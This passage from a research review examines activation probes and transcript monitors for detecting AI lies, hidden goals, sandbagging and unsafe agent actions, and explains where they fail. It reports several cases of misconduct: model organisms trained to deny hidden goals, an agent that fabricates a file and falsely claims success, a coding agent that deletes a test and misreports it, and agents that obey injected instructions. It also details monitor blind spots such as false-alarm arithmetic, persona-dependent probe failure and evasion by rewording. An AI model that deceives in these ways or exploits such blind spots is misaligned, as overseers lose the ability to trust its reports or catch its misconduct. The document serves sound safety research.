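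Gao also notes that *O* must include everything used to compute the activations. A monitor that is given the transcript but not the system prompt fails this condition, and so does a monitor without access to the model's weights if the question is what training has put into them. Two models with different weights can produce the same text for different reasons, and their activations may differ.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the axial probe on model organisms built on Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked two of these models about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying. The team removed the written reasoning, so nothing in the transcripts could show which denial was false. The probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

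A sceptic could reply that the probe had only detected which model it was applied to. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes a similar error in detectors that classify text from numerical representations of it. The detectors were meant to catch models that deliberately did badly on tests. They caught 89% of cases when the texts came from different models, but only 2% when all the texts came from the same model, because they had learned to identify which model wrote each text.

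Another part of the FIBS study answers much of this objection. The team asked each of eight organisms about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have, then compared its false denials with its honest ones. All the denials in each comparison came from the same model, so recognising the model could not have helped. Seven of the organisms came from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), and the team trained the eighth itself. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two trained to hold a secret belief about the user's gender.

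The probes were not the only way to get this information. The team also asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the log-probabilities of the two answers:

log *p*("No") − log *p*("Yes")

This measure comes from asking the same model one more question and reading the probabilities it assigns to its next word. It needs no training and no activations. Its median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The test therefore shows that a transcript can be insufficient, but not that a researcher needs the model's internals to supply what is missing. A behavioural researcher could also look for the hidden goal directly. For example, if an organism invents citations on AI safety, the researcher could ask it for a reading list on that topic.

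The eighth result was poor, with an AUROC of only 0.63 for the denials of an organism that deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism does not believe it has the habit unless its context includes an example of the behaviour. When they added one, the AUROC rose to 0.93, which supports their explanation. Without such a check, anyone could excuse a probe's failure by saying that the model believed its own denial.

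### An earlier negative result

Cooney and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, had reached a much less favourable conclusion in June 2026. They began with a problem in earlier tests, which is that a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may learn the sentence as a reflex. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The researchers surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

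They therefore trained 13 organisms that state their hidden belief in their chain of thought and deny it in their answer. One, for example, assumes that the user is female and uses feminine word endings when translating into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. They then tried four lie detectors on these organisms and on models that lied because of a prompt: two activation probes, a classifier based on log-probabilities, and a language model that read the chain of thought.

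Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When the same base models were prompted to lie, the two probes and the log-probability classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained organisms, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of the three was a new probe the team had trained on follow-up questions. The chain-of-thought reader reached 0.82, but the team had selected organisms that write down their beliefs, which favours a detector that reads them.

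FIBS used seven of these organisms and got much better results. Its training data was far larger and more varied, and its axial probe was more complex than an ordinary linear one. But the untrained comparison of "Yes" and "No" did just as well, so these changes cannot fully explain the improvement. The wording of the question may also have contributed. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked directly whether the model had told the truth, while Cooney and colleagues drew on an earlier log-probability method that relies on answers to unrelated questions.

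The scores are also hard to compare. Balanced accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, so a detector that ranks lies above honest answers can still score low if the threshold is badly placed. AUROC measures only the ranking. Hollinsworth and colleagues also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which probably left them with clearer cases.

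The FIBS results are good evidence that activations can reveal at least some lies instilled by training. Cooney and colleagues had a more demanding use in mind, which was to let a developer claim with at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A detector with an AUROC of 0.997 on one model organism and 0.63 on another cannot support that claim about a model whose goals nobody knows.

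### Second models that reread the transcript

Jiao and Anderson built TACIT, a method that does not need access to the agent's activations. It runs the finished transcript through a small open-weight model and classifies that model's activations, without generating any text. They tested it on six collections of agent transcripts labelled for harm, including cases in which an agent makes a payment when the user asked it only to review an invoice.

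The metric is macro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives equal weight to safe and unsafe transcripts. The best existing guard scored 62.3 on average. A linear probe on Qwen3-4B scored 80.7, and a version that combined several layers reached 86.2.

Much of this lead came from training on other transcripts from the same six collections. When Jiao and Anderson trained on five collections and tested on the sixth, the best version of TACIT averaged 65.7, against 61.1 for the best guard. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the linear probe scored only 58.3, below the guard. They also retrained all of each reading model on the same data to output a verdict directly, and this did about as well as the best version of TACIT. This is what one would expect from Gao's argument, since the transcript contained the information and a model with the right training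 could output it without a probe.

Jiao and Anderson also found that inherently harmful content and unsafe tool use lie along almost perpendicular directions in the activations. A direction that ranked one kind of harm well ranked the other less accurately. A probe's good results on harmful requests therefore give little reason to expect it to catch an agent that deletes a valid test.

A second reader is most useful to outsiders when the model is closed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications and put them under pressure, for example with a corrupted file or a threatening notice. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created its own file with the original name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

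The team replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained a linear probe on the activations at layer 27. Each episode's score was the highest score of any of its tokens. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for reports that contained a false claim. With a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it detected only 18.9% of these episodes. At 2% it detected 56.8%, and at 5% all of them. These detection rates are rough because there were only 37 positive episodes, but they show how much detection can depend on the threshold even when the AUROC is high.

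Only two other episodes in that test were deceptive without a false claim, so the test provides almost no evidence about how well the probe detects misleading omissions like the coding agent's.

### Detection, prediction and the other questions

Nearly all the successes so far have been in detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues, Jiao and Anderson, and Zhang and colleagues all asked whether something had already happened in a transcript. The FIBS paper also cites earlier work, including that of Bergen and colleagues, as a sign that probes can detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

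Prediction has less support. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, built a system that estimates, after each step,

*q*ₜ = *P*(episode is unsafe | steps 1 to *t*)

The method runs the episode through a second model and uses a small network to track how that model's activations change from step to step. Training required only one label per episode. It pushes the risk estimate down throughout safe episodes and lets the estimate rise gradually in unsafe ones, since early steps may contain little evidence.

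Li and colleagues tested how well the estimates separated safe from unsafe episodes before the episodes ended. On four sets of episodes, the version built on Qwen3-4B scored between 76.9 and 96.9 out of 100, where guessing would score 50. The best competing method for each set scored between 62.9 and 79.3. But the version built on Llama-3.1-8B raised an alarm before the end in only 32% to 62% of unsafe episodes, depending on the set. An alarm before the end can also come too late. An alarm at step 150 of the coding agent's episode would count as early, even though the agent had deleted the test at step 140.

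In a stricter test of prediction, Gao used a probe to predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would obey an instruction planted in a tool result. The prediction was made after the agent read the result but before it acted. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, it flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction in at least one of ten attempts.

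A probe for knowing falsehoods could help to rule out one explanation of the deleted test, that the agent took its instructions as permission to remove tests. Such an agent should believe its claim that it had done nothing the user had not asked for. If the probe indicated that the claim was a knowing falsehood, this explanation would become less likely. But the result would not distinguish an agent that trusted its guess at step 60 too much from one with a habit learned in training. It would also depend on the probe correctly identifying beliefs in an agent that had not been instructed to misbehave, which the FIBS agent tasks did not test.

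The FIBS study shows that a probe can detect a model's lies in one setting and miss the same denials in another. The team's own organism recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to people who ask about renting graphics processors, but only if the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The team trained it to behave like the original model for users on the free tier. When the organism told enterprise customers that it did not have this goal, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%. When it gave the same denial to free users, the AUROC was 0.75 and the probe flagged 2%, no more than the false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users does not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who examined the model only as a free user would have had almost no warning of what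 it would do for enterprise customers.

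## How probes hold up over long episodes and in changed settings

On Kimi K3, one of the probes Hollinsworth and colleagues trained caught 92% of the positive steps while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. The 1% is a rate per step, but an operator has to halt or review whole episodes.

### False alarms over a whole episode

Suppose the probe flags each harmless step with probability *p*, independently of the others. As with the run of clean tests earlier, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless episode is

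1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 1% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of 200-step episodes, the operator needs a per-step false-alarm rate of *p* = 1 − 0.99^(1/200), which is about 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000 harmless steps. By the rule of thumb given earlier for clean tests, confirming a rate that low would require running the probe on about 60,000 independent harmless steps without an alarm.

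The AgentDecept results look much weaker when counted by episode. Zhang and colleagues caught 18.9% of the episodes with a false claim at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns. Their episodes averaged 16 turns, so if turns were independent, the same threshold would flag about 15% of harmless episodes, which is hardly better than picking episodes at random. On the same assumption, the threshold that caught every episode with a false claim would flag about 56% of harmless ones.

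Steps in an episode are rarely independent, because each one shares most of its history with the step before. Gao gives the limits for any kind of dependence:

*p* ≤ episode rate ≤ min(1, *np*)

The episode rate equals *p* if the false alarms all fall in the same few episodes, as they might if the probe fired at every step of a security task and never during other work. It reaches *np* if no episode has more than one false alarm. With *p* = 1% and 200 steps, the episode rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, and testing more single steps would not narrow that range.

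A false-alarm rate of 0.005% per step keeps the rate for a 200-step episode to at most 1%, whether or not false alarms cluster, since 200 × 0.005% = 1%. But if they do cluster, a threshold that strict misses more misconduct than necessary. It is better to set the threshold using the highest score from each of many harmless episodes.

### How many harmless episodes a threshold needs

Say the operator collects *m* harmless episodes, notes the highest score in each, and uses the largest of these as the threshold. The threshold may still be too low by chance. If a share *α* of all harmless episodes score above some level, the probability that none of the *m* episodes does is (1 − *α*)ᵐ. In that event the threshold ends up below that level, and the probe will flag more than *α* of harmless episodes in use. To keep the probability of this at or below *δ*, the operator needs

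*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

At 95% confidence (*δ* = 0.05), this gives 29 harmless episodes for a 10% false-alarm rate, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. As with clean tests, the episodes must be independent and come from the same distribution as those the probe will monitor.

These are the minimum numbers needed to set a threshold at all, and meeting them doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch anything. One of Gao's four tests, on a set of web-agent tasks called ST-WebAgentBench, fell short of the minimum. The probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless groups for calibration, too few for even a 10% threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. Its false-positive rate was therefore zero, which someone who saw only that figure might have mistaken for success.

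### A high AUROC and no catches

Gao's test of prompt injection went badly even though it had enough calibration data. The agent worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in tool results, and attempted each case ten times. Gao set the thresholds on 100 calibration cases with harmless attempts, taking the second-highest score as the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget and the fifth-highest for 10%, and then ran the test once.

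The probe described earlier, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught no harmful cases at the 5% setting. Both results can be true if a few harmless cases get the highest scores. Suppose that 8 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful one, and the other 92 score lower. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that allows at most 5 false alarms has to be set above every harmful case, so it catches none of them.

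Gao's main probe read only the last token of the request. Gao compared it with two other monitors. One used the visible text, combining word patterns and task information with forecasts from a larger language model. The other combined this text monitor with the probe. In the test, 38 cases included at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker, 75 included at least one harmless attempt, and many included both.

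| Monitor | Caught at 5% budget (of 38) | False alarms at 5% budget (of 75) | Caught at 10% budget (of 38) | False alarms at 10% budget (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over the request | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Probe, last token | 2 | 0 | 20 | 14 (18.7%) |
| Visible text only | 2 | 2 | 22 | 15 (20.0%) |
| Text and last-token probe | 1 | 0 | 22 | 15 (20.0%) |

Three of the monitors raised nearly twice as many false alarms as the 10% budget allowed. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the last-token probe would exceed the budget by that much only about 0.2% of the time. Gao concludes that the two sets differed. The text monitor also exceeded its budget and caught about as many harmful cases as the probe, so the excess is poor evidence that activations in particular are unreliable.

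The ten attempts per case also make the test harder than a single attempt would, because one alarm on any harmless attempt counts against the monitor. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, at the 10% thresholds the text monitor gave false alarms in 8.8% of cases and the combined monitor in 11.8%, both close to the intended budget, and each caught 64.3% of the harmful cases. But Gao did this calculation after the test, and it included only 14 harmful cases.

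The agent used a small model, and Gao read a single layer and tried one kind of attack. Gao had also set a minimum of 40 harmful cases beforehand, but the test had only 38. Gao says that activation monitors do not fail in general. In two other tests, adding a probe to a text monitor raised detection at the 5% setting from 38% to 64% for recognising high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% for predicting refusals.

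### Directions that change during a conversation

A threshold is useful only if the same score goes on meaning the same thing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, recorded the activations at the answer, and trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They then put a conversation in front of the questions and calculated

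margin = Σ [*φ*(question, correct answer) − *φ*(question, incorrect answer)]

where *φ* is the probe's raw score and the sum runs over the questions. A positive margin means that the probe mostly ranks correct answers higher, and a negative one means that it has them the wrong way round.

The first test was a short exchange in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two reversed answers. After that exchange, the probe's margin on ordinary science questions turned negative. The probe might have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and used the new probe for their main experiments.

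The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin became negative on questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same on general questions. An operator who occasionally checked the probe with general questions would therefore have missed the reversal. The model's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions.

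Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect. When the script had the model argue both sides of a question, the margin moved back and forth as the role changed. Science-fiction stories changed the margin much less, and in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma it changed little. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adjusting its representations to the role it is playing, but they have not established the mechanism. They tested few conversations, and none was an agent's task.

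Other probes have failed after changes that look minor to a person. The FIBS probe missed a denial when the model addressed that denial to free users, and a probe on a web agent failed when Aghzal and colleagues changed the prompt format.

*PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in agents that use tools. Linear probes were trained on Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether an agent's latest step was correct. They were considerably less accurate when the history contained an earlier mistake than when it was correct, even though the steps being judged were identical.

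To find out why, the team built examples in which the history contained a mistake, so a step that fitted the history was wrong and a step that repaired the mistake was right. The probes scored at or below chance, and tended to rate continuing the mistake as more correct than fixing it. They had learned to recognise steps that fit what came before. If the coding agent has already written that a test is outdated, deleting the test fits the history, so a probe like this could rate the deletion as correct because of that remark.

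### Very long inputs at Google

Google DeepMind had a different problem with length when it built probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team trained most of them on short inputs, then tested them on inputs that combined a request with whole code repositories. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

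A probe that averages its scores over all tokens almost stops working when a harmful request takes up only 200 of 900,000 tokens, because those tokens make up about 0.02% of the average. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, has a milder version of this problem because the small weights on harmless tokens add up. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that use the highest score instead. One design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

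| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token, 20 scores added together | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |

Training on long inputs worked but took 22 times the resources. The window probe did nearly as well when trained only on short inputs. The last row shows the false-alarm problem again. When a probe uses the maximum score over a million tokens, a high score on any one of them can cause a false alarm, and this probe flagged most of the ordinary long inputs. Averaging over a few neighbouring tokens first makes one odd token less likely to cause an alarm.

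The best results came from using the window probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either method alone, though the margins of error are wide. The work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. It is good evidence that developers can fix a severe failure on long inputs, but all the probes judged what a user had sent, and the team did not test whether a probe could flag an agent's own behaviour partway through an episode. People who know about a monitor can also word their requests to evade it, and none of these designs reliably prevents that.

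### When stepping in makes things worse

A correct alarm helps only if someone can do something useful with it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* with a small language model that read an agent's transcript and predicted whether the agent would fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to the agent's history. The model was not an activation probe, but an operator would also need a useful way to respond to a probe's alarms.

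Let *f* be the share of tasks the agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that stepping in turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

*f* · *r* − (1 − *f*) · *d*

so stepping in helps only if *f* > *d* / (*r* + *d*). On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38%. No agent improved there. On ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents usually fail, a 50-task trial with Qwen-3-8B gave a failure rate of 89%, with *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%. The formula puts the break-even point at 82%, so the team expected a small gain, and the full test showed one of 2.8 percentage points.

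On HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 57% of tasks when left alone, 51% when the system intervened based on the predictions, and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random. Almost all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer and abandoned it. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would add only 4 to 8 points.

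These experiments measured task success, but a safety operator may care more about preventing damage than finishing the task. If an alarm at step 139 halts the coding agent until a person has reviewed the episode, the agent cannot delete the test before then. The main drawback is that false alarms interrupt harmless work, and there can be many of these interruptions when misconduct is rare. Suppose the agent deletes a test in one episode in 1,000, and the monitor catches 70% of these deletions in time but also flags 1% of harmless episodes. In 10,000 episodes, it would prevent 7 deletions and interrupt about 100 harmless episodes. An operator might accept that for a payroll system but not for a minor coding project.

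### More data, better calibration or a mechanism?

Some of these failures don't depend on how the model works, so an operator can address them without tracing circuits. The operator can count false alarms per episode, collect 299 harmless episodes and run a 50-task trial before letting a monitor interrupt anything. But Gao points out that more calibration data only makes a threshold more certain. It does not help if harmless and harmful cases get similar scores, or if the cases in deployment differ from the calibration set.

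Retraining can sometimes separate the scores better. On the refusal task, Gao trained a probe to rank well only at false alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% setting cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao treats the first result as exploratory because the test results were already known.

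Developers have also made probes more robust in new settings without knowing why the original ones failed. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added an instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, then applied the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC by up to about 0.04 on datasets absent from the probe's training data. Asking for a label of "A" or "B" with no stated meaning worked about as well as asking whether the message was malicious. The improvement is in how the probe ranks messages, so the operator still has to calibrate a threshold. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains a second, small classifier on how a probe's scores rise and fall during a model's reasoning. It reports the largest gains where ordinary probes struggle, and only the second classifier has to be refitted for new data.

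Google did much of the redesign by trial and error against a measurable target, and for this problem that was enough. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Both designs they selected relied on taking maxima, and the final one missed 4.8% of the long attacks.

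Kim and colleagues' work better supports the case for finding out what a probe reads. From the start, they also tested a probe on the model's attention patterns, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token, and a mistake in the history affected this probe less. The examples with repairs and repeated mistakes helped explain the difference, because the attention probe ranked repairs higher clearly more often than chance. The team used this finding to design a method that uses the attention patterns to correct the first probe's score. On ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the method's AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.765 for a last-token probe and 0.760 for a probe that simply pooled both signals. But the team measured whether steps were correct, not whether they were safe, and it found the bias by building test cases rather than by tracing a mechanism.

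The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are harder to fix by adding data. They trained their probe on one kind of reversal and it still failed on others, though training on a wider range of conversations might have helped. The study does not give a mechanistic explanation of how a conversation changes these representations. An operator could use such an explanation to tell when to stop trusting a probe's score.

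Huang and colleagues' experiment with translated names provides the most direct evidence that mechanistic knowledge makes a probe more robust. Their probe did much better on the activations that carried an intermediate result than on those at the last token. The experiment used single prompts. Testing this on long episodes would require comparing a probe on the activations that carry the intermediate result with one retrained on more episodes, at the same false-alarm rate per episode.

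## Attempts to trace the mechanism behind an agent's action

Before placing a probe on the activations that carry an intermediate result, researchers have to find those activations, which they have mostly done on short texts. A standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The two versions are equally long and differ in one word, so they suit activation patching well.

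The researcher patches the activations at one layer and one word from the first version into the second and calculates:

recovery = [*P*(patched) − *P*(second)] / [*P*(first) − *P*(second)]

Each *P* is the probability of "Mary". A recovery of 0 means the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means they were enough to restore the original answer.

In the earliest layers, patching has a large effect only at the changed word. In the last layer, it has an effect only at the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Attention heads in between must have moved the information, and patching them one at a time shows which ones did. The researcher then disables those heads and checks that the model starts getting the names wrong. Researchers ran such experiments on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and found a circuit in which some heads detect the repeated name and others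 copy the remaining name into the answer.

Patching has been applied to code as well as to sentences about names. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) uses it on code with conflicts in its meaning, which the researchers varied in controlled ways. It finds the relevant information concentrated in a small number of activations that affect the output.

### Four conditions that agents rarely meet

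These traces meet four conditions that agents' tasks often lack (see the opening section): a few components produce the behaviour, two runs differ in only one way, the cause lies in the same step as its effect, and the outcome depends only on the model.

The coding agent's decision to delete the test may depend on the instruction, the error messages, the file's name and the agent's own remarks, and the mix may differ between episodes. If a researcher removes the remark at step 60 to make a matched run, the agent may open a different file at step 61, and by step 140 the two runs have little in common.

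The cause of an agent's failure can come before the step where the failure becomes visible. Aghzal and colleagues describe an agent that had to find Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics for Portugal on ESPN's website. It searched Google for "Cristiano Ronaldo Portugal statistics", clicked on his name and ended up on Wikipedia. The click was well formed, but the agent arguably made its mistake one step earlier, when it left ESPN out of its query. A researcher who patched only at the click would miss that mistake.

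In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), linear probes on coding agents' activations predicted the outcome of future edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Information relevant to an action might therefore lie well before the last step, which is a reason not to confine a trace to that step. The result doesn't show that the agents had already settled on those edits, since a probe could also predict the outcome by detecting that a bug is easy to fix.

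An agent's success also depends on its environment, as in the earlier example of the updated website, and patching inside the model cannot identify causes outside it.

Surface-level failures come closer to meeting the conditions for tracing a mechanism. In one example from Aghzal and colleagues, the agent picked the right link to a Hong Kong tour but left a closing bracket out of the command. Researchers have already isolated mechanisms behind several errors of this kind in models that were not acting as agents.

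### A web agent that chose elements that were not there

Aghzal and colleagues used the standard tools to study a common error of web agents. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, carry out tasks on live websites with at most ten actions per task. At each step, the prompt contained the task, up to three earlier steps, a simplified version of the page and a list of available actions. The agent had to write a sentence of reasoning and then choose an action from the list.

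The agent often invented a page element instead of choosing one from the list it was given. When its task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a car dealer, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, though it could have clicked the "Shop" link. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions named page elements that were not on the list.

A few lines of code that compare each action with the list could catch all of these errors before the agent acted, so detecting them requires neither a probe nor a trace. Explaining them is harder, and the study aimed to do that.

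The team used the logit lens, which treats the activations at a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and reads off the words they would produce. Layers 21 to 27 converged on words such as "Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore" when the agent was about to invent an element, and on words from the page when it was about to choose a valid one. The agent seems to have acted on a general idea of what websites offer rather than on what this one offered. Someone could have guessed this from reading a few dozen of the errors, because the invented elements were most often things like search boxes.

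### Where patching stopped

To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, the team used a version of patching that needs no matched run. It adds random noise to one part of the prompt, which disturbs the answer, and then restores the original activations one place at a time. They applied it to cases where the agent had written "Search". The probability of "Search" averaged 0.672 with noise on the task description and 0.325 with noise on the list of actions, so the list clearly mattered.

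Restoring the activations at layer 27 brought back 0.36 of that probability. Layer 27 is the model's last, and restoring the last layer at the point of prediction brings the prediction back whatever route the information took, so this result does not locate the mechanism. Restoring the output of the attention heads or the feed-forward network at one layer was more informative, and recovered at most 0.075 and 0.067 respectively.

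Knowing that the list matters does not help much either, because a list of links has many properties, and any of them might lead the agent to invent a search box. The cause is more obvious when a researcher replaces "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" in a question about location and the answer changes from Paris to Rome. A behavioural experiment could test the most natural guess, that the agent invents a search box when the list has none, by adding one to the list and rerunning the step.

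The part of the prompt responsible for the action also varied from case to case. In half of the steps with a valid action, the agent had already used the same element earlier. Adding noise to the list did not change its choice in those steps, because it could recover the element from its history. Averaging over all the steps would therefore mix at least two ways of reaching a valid action.

The team also tried to build matched runs by taking a step with a valid action, removing that action from the list and running the agent again. Only 38% of these edits produced an invented element. After one more step, the agent chose the same action in the original and edited runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared about half their words.

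This is a serious problem for patching across steps. It is less serious for behavioural reruns, which compare how often something happens and don't need the two runs to stay alike. The edit also gave a causal result, since it turned a valid choice into an invented one in 38% of cases. Patching within the edited step might still be possible for those cases, but removing an entry shifts the position of everything after it, and the agent's reasons in those cases may not be typical.

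### Changing components and steering

If a few components were responsible for the errors, changing them should prevent many of them. The researchers first took steps in which the agent's action was valid and changed one component at a time, multiplying the output of each feed-forward network by ten and adding noise to each attention head. Most changes had little effect. When a change did cause an error, the agent wrote strings like "VA R-1000000000", whereas the references it usually invented were well-formed and named plausible elements. The changes had damaged the model's ability to copy but had not reproduced the behaviour under study.

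They then changed several components at once, strengthening attention heads and weakening feed-forward networks. Steering towards valid actions along a trained probe's direction worked much better. The last column below shows the calculated effect on 1,000 actions, of which 326 would be errors at the agent's usual rate.

| Change to the model | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken | Net gain in valid actions per 1,000 |
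|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads chosen by causal tests tripled, three feed-forward networks halved | 4.4% | 3.5% | −9 |
| All heads in layer 22 tripled, feed-forward networks in layers 22–24 halved | 8.9% | 2.4% | 13 |
| Steering at the end of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% | 62 |
| Steering once the agent has begun to write the action, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 231 |

The second row shows the best result from many attempts that targeted components. Targeting the ten heads that the team had selected by causal tests did more harm than good. This is discouraging for someone who hopes to repair agents by finding the faulty part.

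One reason for the gap may be that every attention head and feed-forward network adds its output to the same running total, called the residual stream. Steering changes this total, so it can counteract many small contributions even if nobody knows where they came from. This favours simple methods for controlling the agent, but steering doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did, because the steering direction could summarise many different causes.

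The steering figures are less certain than they appear in the table. The 85.4% fix rate is consistent with fixing 35 of 41 errors, and it was the best result in a search over 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. At the highest strength tested, the layer 17 direction fixed no errors and broke 96.9% of valid actions. A fair test of steering's usefulness would compare it with a program that rejects invented actions and has the agent try again, but the study did not make this comparison.

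### What the probe had learned

A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the error before the agent had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. Aghzal and colleagues trained it on 1,433 actions and tested it on 356 from other episodes. They infer that the agent has already committed to an invented element by that point. The probe might instead have recognised pages where errors are likely, such as those without a search box. A classifier trained on the text of the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

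Probes applied after the agent had begun to write the action did much better, and did well even at layer 0. Activations at layer 0 reflect little beyond the text itself, so part of the improvement probably came from the words the agent had just written.

The researchers then changed the prompt's list of actions from the JSON data format to a numbered list, keeping the tasks and page elements the same. The probes became much less accurate, and the best steering direction now fixed 58.1% of errors instead of 85.4%, while still breaking 7.0% of valid actions. The direction had encoded something about the format as well as whatever it encoded about the error.

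The drop outside JSON is the study's best evidence for the mechanistic side's warning about shortcuts. An operator who had tested the probe only on JSON would have had no reason to expect it. But training on both formats may be enough to prevent the drop, and even the weakened direction fixed several times as many errors as any change to components.

A sparse autoencoder gave no useful explanation. The ten features that differed most between errors and valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to the errors. But the team tested only one autoencoder, trained on ordinary text, and looked only at layer 27, where the activations mainly determine the next word.

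### Three more studies with "mechanistic" tools

Three other 2026 studies of agents describe their work as mechanistic. None of them traces an agent's decision from its input to its action.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent MechSuits*, combined a probe with steering in agents that work at a command line. *RealControlBench* (2026) cites the work under an earlier title, *AgentLens*. The agents ran on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and were tested on 194 tasks, 98 of them malicious. Before each action, a linear probe predicted whether the agent was about to do something harmful. The probe was 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the model, and beat every language-model judge and guard in the comparison by 2.5 to 6 percentage points.

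The same probe flagged 92% of steps just before a harmful one in Llama and 97% in Qwen. Luo and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of anticipation. The set contained only steps that preceded harm, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The user's malicious instruction was also in the prompt from the start, and a probe that detected it would flag the earlier step without anticipating the harmful one.

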